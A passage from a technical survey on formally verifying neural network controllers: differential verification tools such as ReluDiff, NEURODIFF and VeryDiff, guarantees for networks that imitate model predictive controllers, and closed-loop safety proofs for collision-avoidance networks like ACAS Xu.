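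*NEURODIFF* uses sloping limits instead. If d ranges from l to m, with l < 0 < m, the difference after the ReLU lies between

−l·(d − m)/(m − l) and m·(d − l)/(m − l)

For ReLU(2x) and ReLU(2.1x), these limits are 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05. They are 0.1 apart at every x, while the fixed limits −0.1 and 0.1 are 0.2 apart. Unlike the fixed limits, they still depend on x, so later layers can cancel part of them.

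NEURODIFF also introduces new variables for some of the uncertain differences. Suppose a neuron's difference is only known to lie between −1 and 1, and the next layers add it in one place and subtract it in another. Fixed limits give a range of −2 to 2 for the result, but if a variable s represents the difference, the result is s − s = 0. Each new variable makes the matrices larger, and creating one in a later layer erases those from earlier layers. The tool therefore limits their number and starts with the earliest unstable neurons, because their errors have the most layers to grow through.

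*NEURODIFF* illustrates the gain on a small network and a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. The network has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden layers of two neurons each.

| Method | Limits on the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, then subtraction | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Sloping limits | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Sloping limits and new variables | [−1.65, 1.18] |

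A zonotope gives every unstable neuron a variable of this kind. It is a set of points c + Gα, like the sets in path enumeration, but the only restriction on α is that each entry lies between −1 and 1. Limits are therefore quick to compute, since each coordinate ranges over its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G. Linear layers introduce no error. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and m, the output lies in a strip between λz and λz − λl, where λ = m/(m − l). The zonotope represents the output by the line midway between these bounds, plus a term with one new variable for the position within the strip.

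In the example, x = 2α₁. The two hidden neurons become

- ReLU(x + 1): 1.125 + 1.5α₁ + 0.375α₂
- ReLU(x − 1): 0.125 + 0.5α₁ + 0.375α₃

Multiplying by the weight differences 0.1 and −0.2 gives

f(x) − u(x) = 0.0875 + 0.05α₁ + 0.0375α₂ − 0.075α₃

This lies in [−0.075, 0.25], which proves ε-equivalence for ε = 0.25 without case splits. Separate zonotopes for f and u would share α₁, but each would have its own error variables, so subtracting one zonotope from the other would give the looser bound [−1.35, 1.525].

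*Revisiting Differential Verification*, first posted in October 2024, introduced this combination in a tool called VeryDiff. The tool propagates three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference, and all three share the same α wherever possible.

If the limits are still too loose, all three tools cut the input region in half and try again on each part. In the example, cutting at 0 and then cutting the right half at 1 recovers the exact range [0, 0.2], even with ReluDiff's simpler bounds. To choose which input to cut when a network has several, Paulsen and colleagues estimate how strongly each input affects the difference between the two networks and multiply this by the width of the input's range. In one of their examples, a verifier for single networks would cut x₁ because it affects the output most, although the two networks differ mainly in their response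 to x₂.

### Results on compressed networks

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks: the 45 for ACAS Xu, three that classify handwritten digits and one that recognises a person's activity from phone sensors. They compared each network with a copy whose weights were truncated from 32 to 16 bits, and allowed 30 minutes per query. The table shows how many queries each tool proved.

| Networks and inputs | Queries | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
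|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, ε = 0.05 | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, every pixel ±3 grey levels, ε = 1 | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, three pixels free, ε = 1 | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Activity, every input ±0.1, ε = 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

For one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff proved the claim for all 42 networks in 47 seconds after dividing the input regions into about 66,000 pieces. ReluVal needed more than 66 million pieces and over six hours.

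The two networks in each pair are nearly identical, since truncation changes most weights by less than about 0.1%. ReluDiff also checked only one output per query, whereas ε-equivalence requires a limit on the difference in all five ACAS Xu scores.

*NEURODIFF* uses the same 49 pairs and reports speed-ups of up to 1,000 times over ReluDiff, with bounds up to five times tighter. These are best-case figures, so they give little idea of performance on a typical query.

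The experiments with VeryDiff used pairs that differ more. Other researchers had removed 5 to 30% of the neurons from the ACAS Xu networks and 5% from a digit network. *Revisiting Differential Verification* reports 306 queries on the ACAS Xu networks, with ε = 0.05, and 701 on the digit network, with ε = 1. Each tool had two minutes per query on a single processor thread. The comparison included α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

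| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved | ACAS Xu, refuted | Digits, proved | Digits, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| Path enumeration | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MIP | 16 | 3 | – | – |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS Xu queries, although it is not a complete verifier. Just over half of its answers were counterexamples, so removing neurons often moved a score by more than 0.05. On the digit network, α,β-CROWN and path enumeration found more counterexamples than VeryDiff. Finding a counterexample depends more on a good search than on differential bounds, which help with proofs.

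In a separate comparison on NEURODIFF's easier task, which concerns a single output, VeryDiff proved 169 of 338 ACAS Xu queries and NEURODIFF proved 121. VeryDiff was typically 43 times faster on the queries that both solved. On the digit networks, it was typically only 4.5 times faster.

VeryDiff is a newer program than its rivals, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of bounding the difference. A better test compares VeryDiff with and without the difference zonotope. With the difference zonotope, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many ε-equivalence queries on the pruned digit network. On ACAS Xu, it also solved more queries, but it took longer on the typical query that both versions could solve.

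### Why the chosen action is harder to verify

Suppose a verifier has shown that the network's margin between two actions is at most e below the reference's. When the reference's own margin is less than e, this bound does not rule out the network preferring the other action. Top-1 equivalence requires agreement on these near-ties too, so the bound does not prove it. Tightening e reduces the set of such inputs but does not eliminate it unless e reaches zero.

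Experiments with VeryDiff are consistent with this argument because the difference zonotope slowed top-1 proofs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* concludes that the limitation applies to differential verification whatever kind of bounds a tool uses.

The paper's solution is to leave out inputs where the reference is unsure. Many classifiers convert their scores into confidences with the softmax function, which gives action i the confidence exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ). For a threshold δ of at least 0.5, the new claim is

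- δ-top-1 equivalence: for all x in X at which the reference has confidence of at least δ in some action, the network chooses that action

A confidence of δ means that the best score leads every other score by at least t = ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and 4.6 for δ = 0.99. If e is no greater than t, the network's margin cannot become negative, which proves δ-top-1 equivalence. An ε-equivalence proof with ε = 1 therefore implies δ-top-1 equivalence for δ = 0.89, by the 2ε rule from the first section.

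With more than two actions, the condition on t also admits some inputs on which the reference's confidence is below δ. If there are five actions and δ = 0.9, that confidence may be as low as 69%. The proof is still valid, but the tool has to prove slightly more than the claim requires, so it may fail even when the claim is true.

VeryDiff's best-known result is a median speed-up of 324.5 times over α,β-CROWN in checking δ-top-1 equivalence. For ε-equivalence on ACAS Xu, the median speed-up was 15.4 times. The larger speed-up comes from tests on small networks that sort particle jets into five classes for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a classifier has to run on custom hardware in real time. These networks have 16 inputs and either two hidden layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons or four layers of 20. Removing 10 to 50% of the neurons and briefly retraining the networks gave 40 pairs to compare.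 The input regions were boxes extending up to three standard deviations from the mean of each input, much wider than the small neighbourhoods around single images in the digit tests.

VeryDiff produced 77 proofs and α,β-CROWN produced 18. The median covers only queries that both tools solved, so it includes at most 18 cases. Both tools ran on one processor thread, which disadvantages α,β-CROWN because it can use graphics processors. Comparing VeryDiff with and without the difference zonotope avoids this problem. At δ = 0.99, the difference zonotope made VeryDiff up to 677 times faster.

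Some of the proofs are also weak. α,β-CROWN obtained a guarantee for only ten of the networks, and for three of these neither tool could prove anything below δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. The pruning may be partly responsible, since the original networks were about 75% accurate but 17 of the 40 compressed versions fell below 60%. Many of the unproved claims are therefore probably false.

Softmax confidence may have no useful meaning for a controller. The ACAS Xu scores are not probability estimates, so an engineer would do better to set the required margin t directly. With scores between −0.5 and 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the margin would have to exceed 0.1, a tenth of the score range. Julian and colleagues found small margins in many states of the table, so a claim limited to states above that threshold could leave out a large part of the operating range, including the states where the advisory changes.

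### One network with two inputs

Differential bounds also work for a single network that receives two slightly different inputs. The weights are identical, so the term (v − w)·a disappears, but the difference starts as the gap between the inputs instead of zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses these bounds to prove global robustness: for any two inputs in the region that lie within a given distance of each other, a confident classification does not change.

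Under the original definition, a confident classification must not change to any other, even an uncertain one. Athavale and colleagues found that even networks that seem secure can fail this test. They propose a weaker version that requires the two classifications to match only if both are confident, which suits systems where a person reviews the uncertain cases.

Their tool, TwoSafe, builds on VeryDiff. They report that it handles networks with a layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, the size of an ACAS Xu network, while the previous method reached 15 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues had attempted a related proof with two copies of a network inside Reluplex and succeeded only on small networks, but the results are only loosely comparable because the property they tried to prove had no confidence threshold.

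### References that are not similar networks

All of these equivalence tools need a second network that resembles the first. ReluDiff and NEURODIFF require the same layers and the same number of neurons, though engineers can represent a removed neuron by setting its weights to zero. VeryDiff requires only the same number of layers and pads the narrower ones. None of these tools can directly compare a network with a lookup table or an optimisation routine, because those have no layers or neurons.

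One reply is to rewrite the reference as a network. This is easy for the clipped linear law, which needs two ReLUs per output. A ReLU network can also represent any other continuous piecewise linear function exactly, but not a table with jumps.

Rewriting does not make the weights similar, however. Suppose training had produced the same f but with its two hidden neurons in the opposite order. The function is unchanged, but the verifier now pairs ReLU(x + 1) in the reference with ReLU(x − 1) in the network, and vice versa. The rules above then give

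f(x) − u(x) ∈ 0.8·[−2, 0] − 0.9·[0, 2] + 1.8·[0, 3] − 1.9·[0, 1] = [−5.3, 5.4]

This is worse than the [−3.7, 3.8] from separate bounds. Here an engineer could swap the neurons back, but a network trained from scratch to imitate a controller may have no neurons that match those of the rewritten controller. The evaluations of ReluDiff, NEURODIFF and VeryDiff do not test this reply, because every pair in them is a trained network and a modified version of it.

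Another reply is to use a checked network as the reference for its successors, because any change to the weights invalidates earlier proofs. If a network is within ε₁ of the reference and its successor is within ε₂ of that network, the successor is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the reference. Changing the weight 0.9 in the example to 0.95 lowers the output by 0.05·ReLU(x + 1), which is at most 0.15. The earlier proof put f − u in [0, 0.2], so the new difference lies in [−0.15, 0.2]. This proves with almost no computation that the new network is within 0.2 of the reference. The gap is actually at most 0.1, but this method does not prove that, and its bound loosens with each further update.

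Good evidence supports this use. VeryDiff proved about half of the ε-equivalence queries on pruned ACAS Xu networks. The difference zonotope also let it solve more such queries on digit-recognition networks retrained after 21% or 51% of their weights were removed. *Revisiting Differential Verification* warns that the advantage may shrink as the two networks' weights become more different.

But a chain of proofs must also start with a proof that a network agrees with the original reference, and these tools do not provide one. For the five ACAS Xu networks that Boniol and colleagues compared with the networks' reference tables, top-1 agreement does not hold over the full range.

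Global robustness might provide a first step toward proving equivalence for a better network. An engineer could run the network at every grid point to check that it matches the table there, then prove that a confident choice does not change within half a grid cell. Since the table's scores are constant within a cell, the two results would establish top-1 equivalence throughout every cell where the network is confident at the grid point. The proof would need the stricter definition of robustness, because the weaker one allows a confident choice to change into an uncertain one. It would also leave gaps along the boundaries between advisories, where the network has to switch actions.

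## The view that the reference should be designed to tolerate the network's error

A proof that a network stays within 0.2 of its reference doesn't show whether 0.2 is close enough. Control engineers often settle that first by choosing a tolerance η and designing the reference so that the system stays safe even when every command is off by up to η. Any network proven to stay within η of that reference also keeps the system safe, so exact agreement is unnecessary.

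The approach suits commands that vary continuously, such as a thrust or a steering angle. It does not work for ACAS Xu, because turning right instead of left is a different manoeuvre, even if the two scores were close.

### Model predictive control

The reference is usually a model predictive controller. Model predictive control (MPC) relies on a model of the plant, which is the system that the controller steers. Let g(x, v) be the state that follows x when the command is v. At each step, the controller measures x and plans n steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem:

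- minimise ℓ(s₀, v₀) + … + ℓ(sₙ₋₁, vₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ)
- subject to s₀ = x and sₖ₊₁ = g(sₖ, vₖ)
- with every planned state sₖ and command vₖ within its limits, and sₙ inside a terminal set

The stage cost ℓ penalises distance from the target and control effort, and V penalises the distance that remains at the end of the plan. The controller applies only the first command, so u(x) = v₀, then measures the new state and plans again.

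Engineers want two properties from such a controller. Recursive feasibility means that if the problem has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next, so the controller always has a permitted plan. Stability means that the state returns to the target and stays there. The terminal set, a small region around the target in which a simple control law is known to work, provides both. At the next step, the controller can drop the first command of the old plan and append one command from the simple law. This gives a permitted plan whose cost is at least ℓ(x, v₀) lower than the old plan's. The optimal cost therefore falls at every step until the state reaches the target, which makes it a Lyapunov function.

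The argument fails if the next state differs from the planned one, since the plan may have passed very close to a limit. Robust MPC therefore plans with narrower limits, and narrows them further at later steps because errors accumulate.

Solving the optimization problem can take too long. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018), solving it took 0.71 seconds on average for each command to a chemical reactor, although the reactor model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. The network computed a command in 3 milliseconds.

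### How the guarantee transfers

The argument has five steps:

1. Choose a tolerance η.
2. Design the reference u, together with a set S of states, so that for every x in S and every error d with |d| ≤ η, the command u(x) + d is within the actuator's limits and the next state g(x, u(x) + d) is in S.
3. Train the network f and prove that |f(x) − u(x)| ≤ η for all x in S.
4. At any x in S, let d = f(x) − u(x). The network's command is then u(x) + d with |d| ≤ η, so by step 2 the next state is in S.
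5. Apply step 4 to the next state, and so on. A system that starts in S never leaves it.

Step 3 is ε-equivalence with ε = η and S as the input region. It concerns one input at a time, yet the conclusion covers unlimited running time. The argument uses only the difference between the network's output and the reference's output at each state the system reaches under the network. It doesn't require the system to follow the path it would take under the reference, and the two paths may diverge. The error bound therefore has to hold throughout S, not just near the states the system would visit under the reference.

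The stability guarantee is weaker for the network than for the reference. Hertneck and colleagues prove that the state converges to a region around the target, and the region's size depends on η.

### The example as a closed loop

Suppose the clipped controller u and the slightly inaccurate network f from the earlier sections steer the plant

x′ = 1.2x + v

where x′ is the next state. Without control, x grows by 20% per step. Under the reference, x′ = 0.2x when x is between −1 and 1. Between 1 and 2, x′ = 1.2x − 1, which is at most 1.4, and negative states behave symmetrically. An error d in the command shifts the next state by d. The reference therefore keeps x within [−2, 2] for any error up to 0.6.

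The case-by-case proof showed that f is within 0.2 of u, so the network also keeps x within [−2, 2]. The looser differential bounds of 0.25 and 0.3 would also have been enough, but the MIP solver's bound of 1.05 before branching would not.

An actuator limited to [−1, 1] cannot carry out a reference command of −1 with an error of −0.2. One remedy is to clip the network's output to [−1, 1], which never moves it further from the reference's output. Robust MPC instead reserves part of the actuator's range for the error.

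With the network, however, x settles at 1/7, or about 0.143, instead of 0, because between −1 and 1 the network's command is 0.1 − 0.9x, which gives x′ = 0.3x + 0.1. The error bound permits this offset. When x is near 0, the bound guarantees only that |x′| ≤ 0.2|x| + 0.2, which keeps the final state within 0.25 of the target. A steady offset may be fine when controlling a tank's temperature, but not when the controller's job is to remove such an offset.

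*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) removes the offset by switching to a linear law near the target. The switch happens inside a region that the state cannot leave under the linear law, whatever the error. In the example, this region is [−0.75, 0.75], because 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.75. A state that starts at 2 enters it after three steps under the network. From then on the command is exactly −x, so x′ = 0.2x and the state converges to 0. Hertneck and colleagues suggest a similar switch inside the terminal set.

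### Checking sampled runs

Step 3 is the hard part, and researchers have tried three ways of doing it. Hertneck and colleagues use statistics. They start the network-controlled plant at random states in S and simulate it until it reaches the terminal set. A run counts as good if the network stays within η of the MPC at every state along the way. They then apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to lie from the true average. If a fraction m of p runs is good, then with confidence 1 − c the probability that a new run is good is at least

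m − √(ln(2/c) / (2p))

Hertneck and colleagues' reactor has two state variables, temperature and concentration, and one command, the coolant flow. They set η to 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the coolant range. They trained a network with 102 hidden neurons on 1.6 million MPC solutions and then simulated 34,980 runs, of which 99.87% were good. With c = 0.01, the formula gives 0.99, so with 99% confidence, at least 99% of random starting states lead to a run that respects the limits and reaches the target region. The procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC, which they say parallel computing could shorten considerably.

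This is weaker than ε-equivalence. A success rate of 99.87% means that about 45 runs broke the tolerance, and each contains a counterexample to the claim that f is within η of u throughout S. Those runs may still have been safe, but the transfer argument does not cover them. The confidence level also holds only for a single check with a sample size fixed in advance. When a check fails, the procedure allows more runs and another check, which gives an unsuitable network several chances to pass.

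In return, the method works for nonlinear plants and any kind of network. The number of runs Hoeffding's inequality requires does not depend on the number of state variables, although the amount of training data does.

### Computing the largest error exactly

Schwan and colleagues use a mixed-integer program to compute the largest difference between the network and the MPC. The network part uses one binary variable per ReLU, as in the earlier equivalence proofs. The MPC part is new, because the MPC's output is the solution of an optimisation problem.

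If the plant is linear, the costs are quadratic and the limits are linear, the MPC problem is a quadratic program. Its solution is the only point that satisfies a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. These give each limit a multiplier, which measures how strongly the limit constrains the solution. Either the solution touches the limit or the multiplier is zero, and one binary variable per limit selects the case. The solver can then treat the reference as a list of constraints instead of solving one optimisation problem inside another.

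The clipped controller shows how this works. Its output is the v that minimises ½(v + x)² subject to −1 ≤ v ≤ 1, and the conditions are

- v + x + λ₁ − λ₂ = 0
- λ₁ ≥ 0 and v ≤ 1, with λ₁ = 0 or v = 1
- λ₂ ≥ 0 and v ≥ −1, with λ₂ = 0 or v = −1

At x = 1.5, the only solution is v = −1 with λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 0.5. An MPC controller has limits on every state and command at every planned step, so it needs many more multipliers.

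The answer is certain and covers every input in the region, but it can take a long time to compute. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) tested the method on a linear plant with four state variables and two commands, controlled by an MPC with a nine-step horizon. Sosnin and Tsay trained 100 networks with six layers of ten ReLUs and 100 with a single layer of 60. They limited the solver to an hour per network on up to 32 processor threads.

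Sosnin and Tsay compared eight ways of computing the limits on each neuron's input. The solver finished for 63 to 73 of the deep networks, depending on the method, and for only 19 to 25 of the wide ones. For deep networks, the average solving time was 1,238 seconds with plain interval arithmetic and 885 seconds with the tightest limits, which took about five seconds to compute.

They conclude that most of the difficulty comes from encoding the MPC, which tighter limits on the neurons do not make easier. Upper and lower limits on four states and two commands over nine steps require more than 100 binary variables, while the network needs 60. In another experiment that supports this explanation, they left out the MPC and asked how far the system could move in one direction in four steps under the network alone. The solver then finished for all 100 wide networks, even though four copies of the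 network contain 240 ReLUs.

Stopping the solver early is also riskier here than in the comparisons between two networks. Sosnin and Tsay note that the relaxed problem, in which the binary variables may take fractional values, is unbounded, so the solver has no upper limit on the error before it starts branching.

Schwan and colleagues also offer a test that does not use a single tolerance for all states. At each state, they compare the cost of the reference's optimal plan with the cost of the best plan that begins with the network's command. The network passes if the extra cost is below the current stage cost by at least a small margin that grows with the distance from the target. The MPC's optimal cost then still falls at each step, so it remains a Lyapunov function under the network. The test allows larger errors far from the target but none at the target itself, where the example network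 would fail because f(0) = 0.1.

This test requires solving a mixed-integer program with a quadratic objective, which is usually harder to solve. In a case study of a DC–DC power converter, Schwan and colleagues found that the test could verify more networks than an earlier method based on the worst-case error and the steepness of the network, but needed more computation.

### Fixing the conditions before training

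The third method limits how much either function can change between test inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Let L be the constant for the network and M the constant for the reference. If p is the training input nearest to x, then

|f(x) − u(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(p)| + |f(p) − u(p)| + |u(p) − u(x)| ≤ (L + M)r + e

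where r is the distance from x to p and e is the largest error at any training input. To guarantee a tolerance η, engineers therefore need a training input within r = (η − e)/(L + M) of every state.

In the example, L = 0.9 and M = 1. Ten inputs, spaced 0.4 apart from −1.8 to 1.8, put every x within 0.2 of a test point. The largest error at these points is 0.2, at x = 1. The bound is (0.9 + 1) × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.58, which is below 0.6, so ten evaluations prove that the network is safe. A tall spike between test inputs, like the one in the first section, would need steep sides, which would raise L and push the bound above 0.6.

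Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, use this formula to decide how densely to sample before training. To reduce the number of samples, they train the network to match the slope of the MPC as well as its output. They tested this with 350 training inputs on an inverted pendulum with two state variables and one command. The largest training error fell from 3.23 to 1.82, and the network's Lipschitz constant fell from 384 to 208.

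These values are still far too high for a useful certificate. Even if M were zero, guaranteeing that the error never exceeds 2.82 would require more than 300,000 training inputs. The MPC in this experiment also had no built-in tolerance for the network's error. Both networks balanced the pendulum in simulation but broke its state limits, 40% of the time with the new training and 47% without it.

In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) combine the formula with a robust MPC. Their main example is a simulated reactor with four concentrations as its state and one feed concentration as the command. They set η to 0.05, a tenth of the command's range, and rescale the weights during training to keep L below 3.5. With M estimated at 3.15 and 0.01 allowed for e, every state must lie within 0.006 of a training input,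 which took 6,417,883 inputs. Their MPC takes 20.73 milliseconds on average to compute a command, so computing all of them would take about 37 hours on one processor thread. The finished network takes 0.59 milliseconds per command. Over 16,000 steps from 100 starting states, its largest error was 0.00086, nearly 60 times smaller than the tolerance.

The certificate is not a complete guarantee, because M is the steepest slope found at 10,000 sampled states and the true maximum may be higher. There is some room for this, since the network's largest training error was only 0.0014 and the bound would hold for any M up to about 4.6. The proof also requires the nearby training input to lie in the same smooth piece of the MPC law as the current state. In the 2026 paper, Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense sampling does not ensure this. When random disturbances act on the plant, their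 final theorem holds with probability one ("almost surely"), because the state almost never lands exactly on a boundary between smooth pieces.

The table compares the experiments. Percentages give the tolerance as a share of the command's range.

| Plant | State variables | Tolerance | Offline work | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, sampled runs | 2 | 0.0051 (0.26%) | about 500 hours | 99% of starting states, with 99% confidence |
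| Linear plant, MIP | 4 | none set; computes the largest error | up to 1 hour per network | certain if the solver finishes |
| Pendulum, slope matching | 2 | none certified | 350 MPC solutions | none |
| Drone altitude, dense sampling | 2 | 3 newtons (5%) | 1.2 million MPC solutions | depends on estimated slopes |
| Reactor, dense sampling | 4 | 0.05 (10%) | 6.4 million MPC solutions | depends on estimated slopes |

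### Comparing two closed loops

Engineers who retrain a network may want to reuse the safety proof of the old version. Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, ask how far apart two copies of the same plant can drift if each has a different network. ε-equivalence alone is not enough to determine this, because after the first step the two plants are in different states and the networks no longer receive the same input.

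Habeeb and colleagues therefore define (L, ε)-conformance, which requires for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ in the region that

|f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)| ≤ L|x₁ − x₂| + ε

To check it, they join the two networks into one that outputs the distance between the inputs and the distance between the commands. They then use nnenum, a verifier based on path enumeration, to look for a violation. For a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bv, they prove that after k steps the states differ by at most

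‖B‖ε(hᵏ − 1)/(h − 1), where h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L

with ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ measuring the size of the two matrices. If the old system stays further than this from every unsafe state for k steps, the new one is safe for k steps too.

The method was tested on a simulated rocket landing with two state variables, height and speed, and one command, the thrust. The five networks had between two and six hidden layers and up to 500 neurons per layer. The verifier usually found violations within seconds, while proofs took longer. With L = 1 and ε = 2, the formula limits the sum of the gaps in height and speed between the two rockets to 3.2 after ten steps. After 100 steps the limit is about 30,000, for a rocket that starts at a height of 60. If the plant is modified so that height and speed shrink by a fifth at each step without any thrust, h is below 1 and the limit never exceeds about 2.

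The example shows why the limit grows so fast. The reference and the network are (1, 0.2)-conformant, so h = 1.2 + 1 = 2.2.

| Step | State under u | State under f | Difference | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.385 | 0.249 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.188 | 3.74 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.165 | 0.159 | 8.42 |

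The controller subtracts most of what the plant adds, but the formula ignores their signs and adds their sizes. By step 5 the limit is more than twice the width of [−2, 2], the interval that the robustness argument already guarantees for both systems. Habeeb and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are much larger than the actual differences and plan to look for tighter ones. Their method's one advantage over the transfer argument is that nobody has to design the first controller to tolerate errors.

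### What the tolerance costs

A reference that tolerates larger errors must be more conservative. In the example, the clipped controller can keep x within ±5(1 − η). This range is ±5 with exact commands, ±4 with errors up to 0.2 and ±2 with errors up to 0.6.

The loss can be greater for a controller that plans many steps ahead. The drone in the 2026 paper by Alsmeier and colleagues plans 30 steps ahead, and its model allows errors to grow by 5% per step. By the end of the plan, the narrowed limits exclude 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range. With 60 steps, the same formula would exclude every altitude. Alsmeier and colleagues chose 30 steps as a compromise. They say a second feedback law, which pulls the real state back towards the planned one, could slow the growth in errors, but only under additional assumptions.

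Hertneck and colleagues build such a correction into their margins, which therefore level off as the plan gets longer. An error of 0.25% of the coolant range still narrows the state limits by about 27% at the end of their 180-step plan. They calculate that in this case an older robust design would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no training could achieve.

Larger tolerances make the proof easier but reduce the operating range of the reference. With dense sampling, the effort of verifying the network grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The four-variable reactor needed training inputs about 0.006 apart over a range of 0.4 for each variable. A fifth variable with the same range and spacing would multiply the number of inputs by about 67, to over 400 million, and computing the commands on one thread would take more than three months. Alsmeier and colleagues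 reply that the work happens offline and does not slow the finished network. They propose dividing the state space into parts with separate Lipschitz constants and sampling more densely where the system actually goes.

The plant model must also be right, since every step of the transfer argument after the error bound uses g. If the true factor in the example were 1.6 instead of 1.2, the reference would let x go from 2 to 2.2, and so would a network that agreed with it perfectly. Spare tolerance offers some protection, because the network's error uses at most 0.2 of the 0.6 tolerance and the remaining 0.4 covers any factor up to 1.4.

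Robust MPC can set aside such a reserve explicitly. In the four-variable reactor, the design allows the network's error to shift the state by up to 0.0025 per step and allows another 0.001 for everything else, including errors in the model. The simulated disturbances stayed within 0.001 by construction. For a real reactor, engineers would have to establish that bound by measurement, because it does not follow from any proof about the network.

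## The view that safety should be proved instead of agreement

A network can fail the equivalence check and still control the plant x′ = 1.2x + v from the previous section safely. If the network computes h(x) = −0.3x, then at x = 1 it outputs −0.3 where the reference outputs −1, and the difference exceeds the tolerance of 0.6. But the plant then follows x′ = 0.9x, so the state stays in [−2, 2] and converges to 0, which it did not do under the network f, with its offset of 1/7. Researchers who would rather prove safety directly take this to show that agreement with one controller is too strict a requirement, because many different actions may be safe in the same state.

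Agreement can also be too weak to guarantee safety. The clipped controller can barely hold the state at x = 5, because 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. A network that commands −0.99 for x ≥ 5 agrees with it to within 0.01, but the next state is 5.01, the plant amplifies the excess at every step, and after 30 steps x is about 17. Robust MPC avoids this by building a margin into the reference, but not every reference has one. If the reference is itself wrong, a network that agrees with it exactly will make the same mistakes.

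*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) adds an argument from certification practice. Aviation standards break the requirements on an aircraft down until every component has a complete specification, then check each component against its own. A network's specification is usually a set of training examples, which is not complete. Even if it were complete, training would not guarantee that the network meets it, so the check may fail because the network deviates from it. The five ACAS Xu networks that Boniol and colleagues compared with their tables do deviate, so nobody can prove full agreement for them, but they might still be safe.

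### Following every encounter forwards

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check properties that each concern a single decision, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of decisions, so a safety proof has to cover the closed loop. It must rule out a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Julian and Kochenderfer gave such a proof for two simplified systems that they built in the style of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. The method has five steps:

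1. Divide the range of states into small boxes, or cells.
2. For each cell, use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that the networks could give somewhere in the cell.
3. Mark as reachable all cells in which an encounter can begin.
4. For each reachable cell and each of its possible advisories, compute limits on the state one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps them.
5. Repeat step 4 until a collision cell becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

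If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no collision cell, the aircraft stay apart throughout the encounter. The method treats any advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it, so a reachable collision cell does not prove that a collision can happen.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved that VerticalCAS is safe against an intruder in level flight, even though its nine networks choose the table's advisory only 94.9% of the time and so are not top-1 equivalent to it. This is the most direct support for proving safety instead of agreement. The proof allows the pilot's vertical acceleration to differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. At 6, the method could no longer prove safety. The method needed 653,600 cells and 52.5 million ReluVal queries, which took 5.5 processor-hours.

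HorizontalCAS was harder. With the two aircraft at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, the method needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. It proved a separation of 1,046 feet, provided the intruder flies straight and the other aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate. A slight variation in the turn rates made a collision cell reachable.

The proofs also failed under other realistic complications. When the pilot of the VerticalCAS aircraft reacts three seconds late, the networks can keep reversing their advice until the aircraft meet. Adding a rule that blocks the second reversal made the proof succeed again. For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety with position errors of 5%, or when the two aircraft had equal speed. They note that no such proof is possible in general against an intruder that manoeuvres at least as well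 as the aircraft it is chasing.

### Partial proofs for the ACAS Xu networks

Clavière and colleagues worked on the ACAS Xu networks themselves. They placed both aircraft at the same altitude, which leaves five of the 45 networks in use, and fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second. The intruder flies straight and first appears 8,000 feet away. Their method also moves forwards from the start of the encounter, but it bounds the aircraft's motion between decisions. Julian and Kochenderfer checked the positions only once a second.

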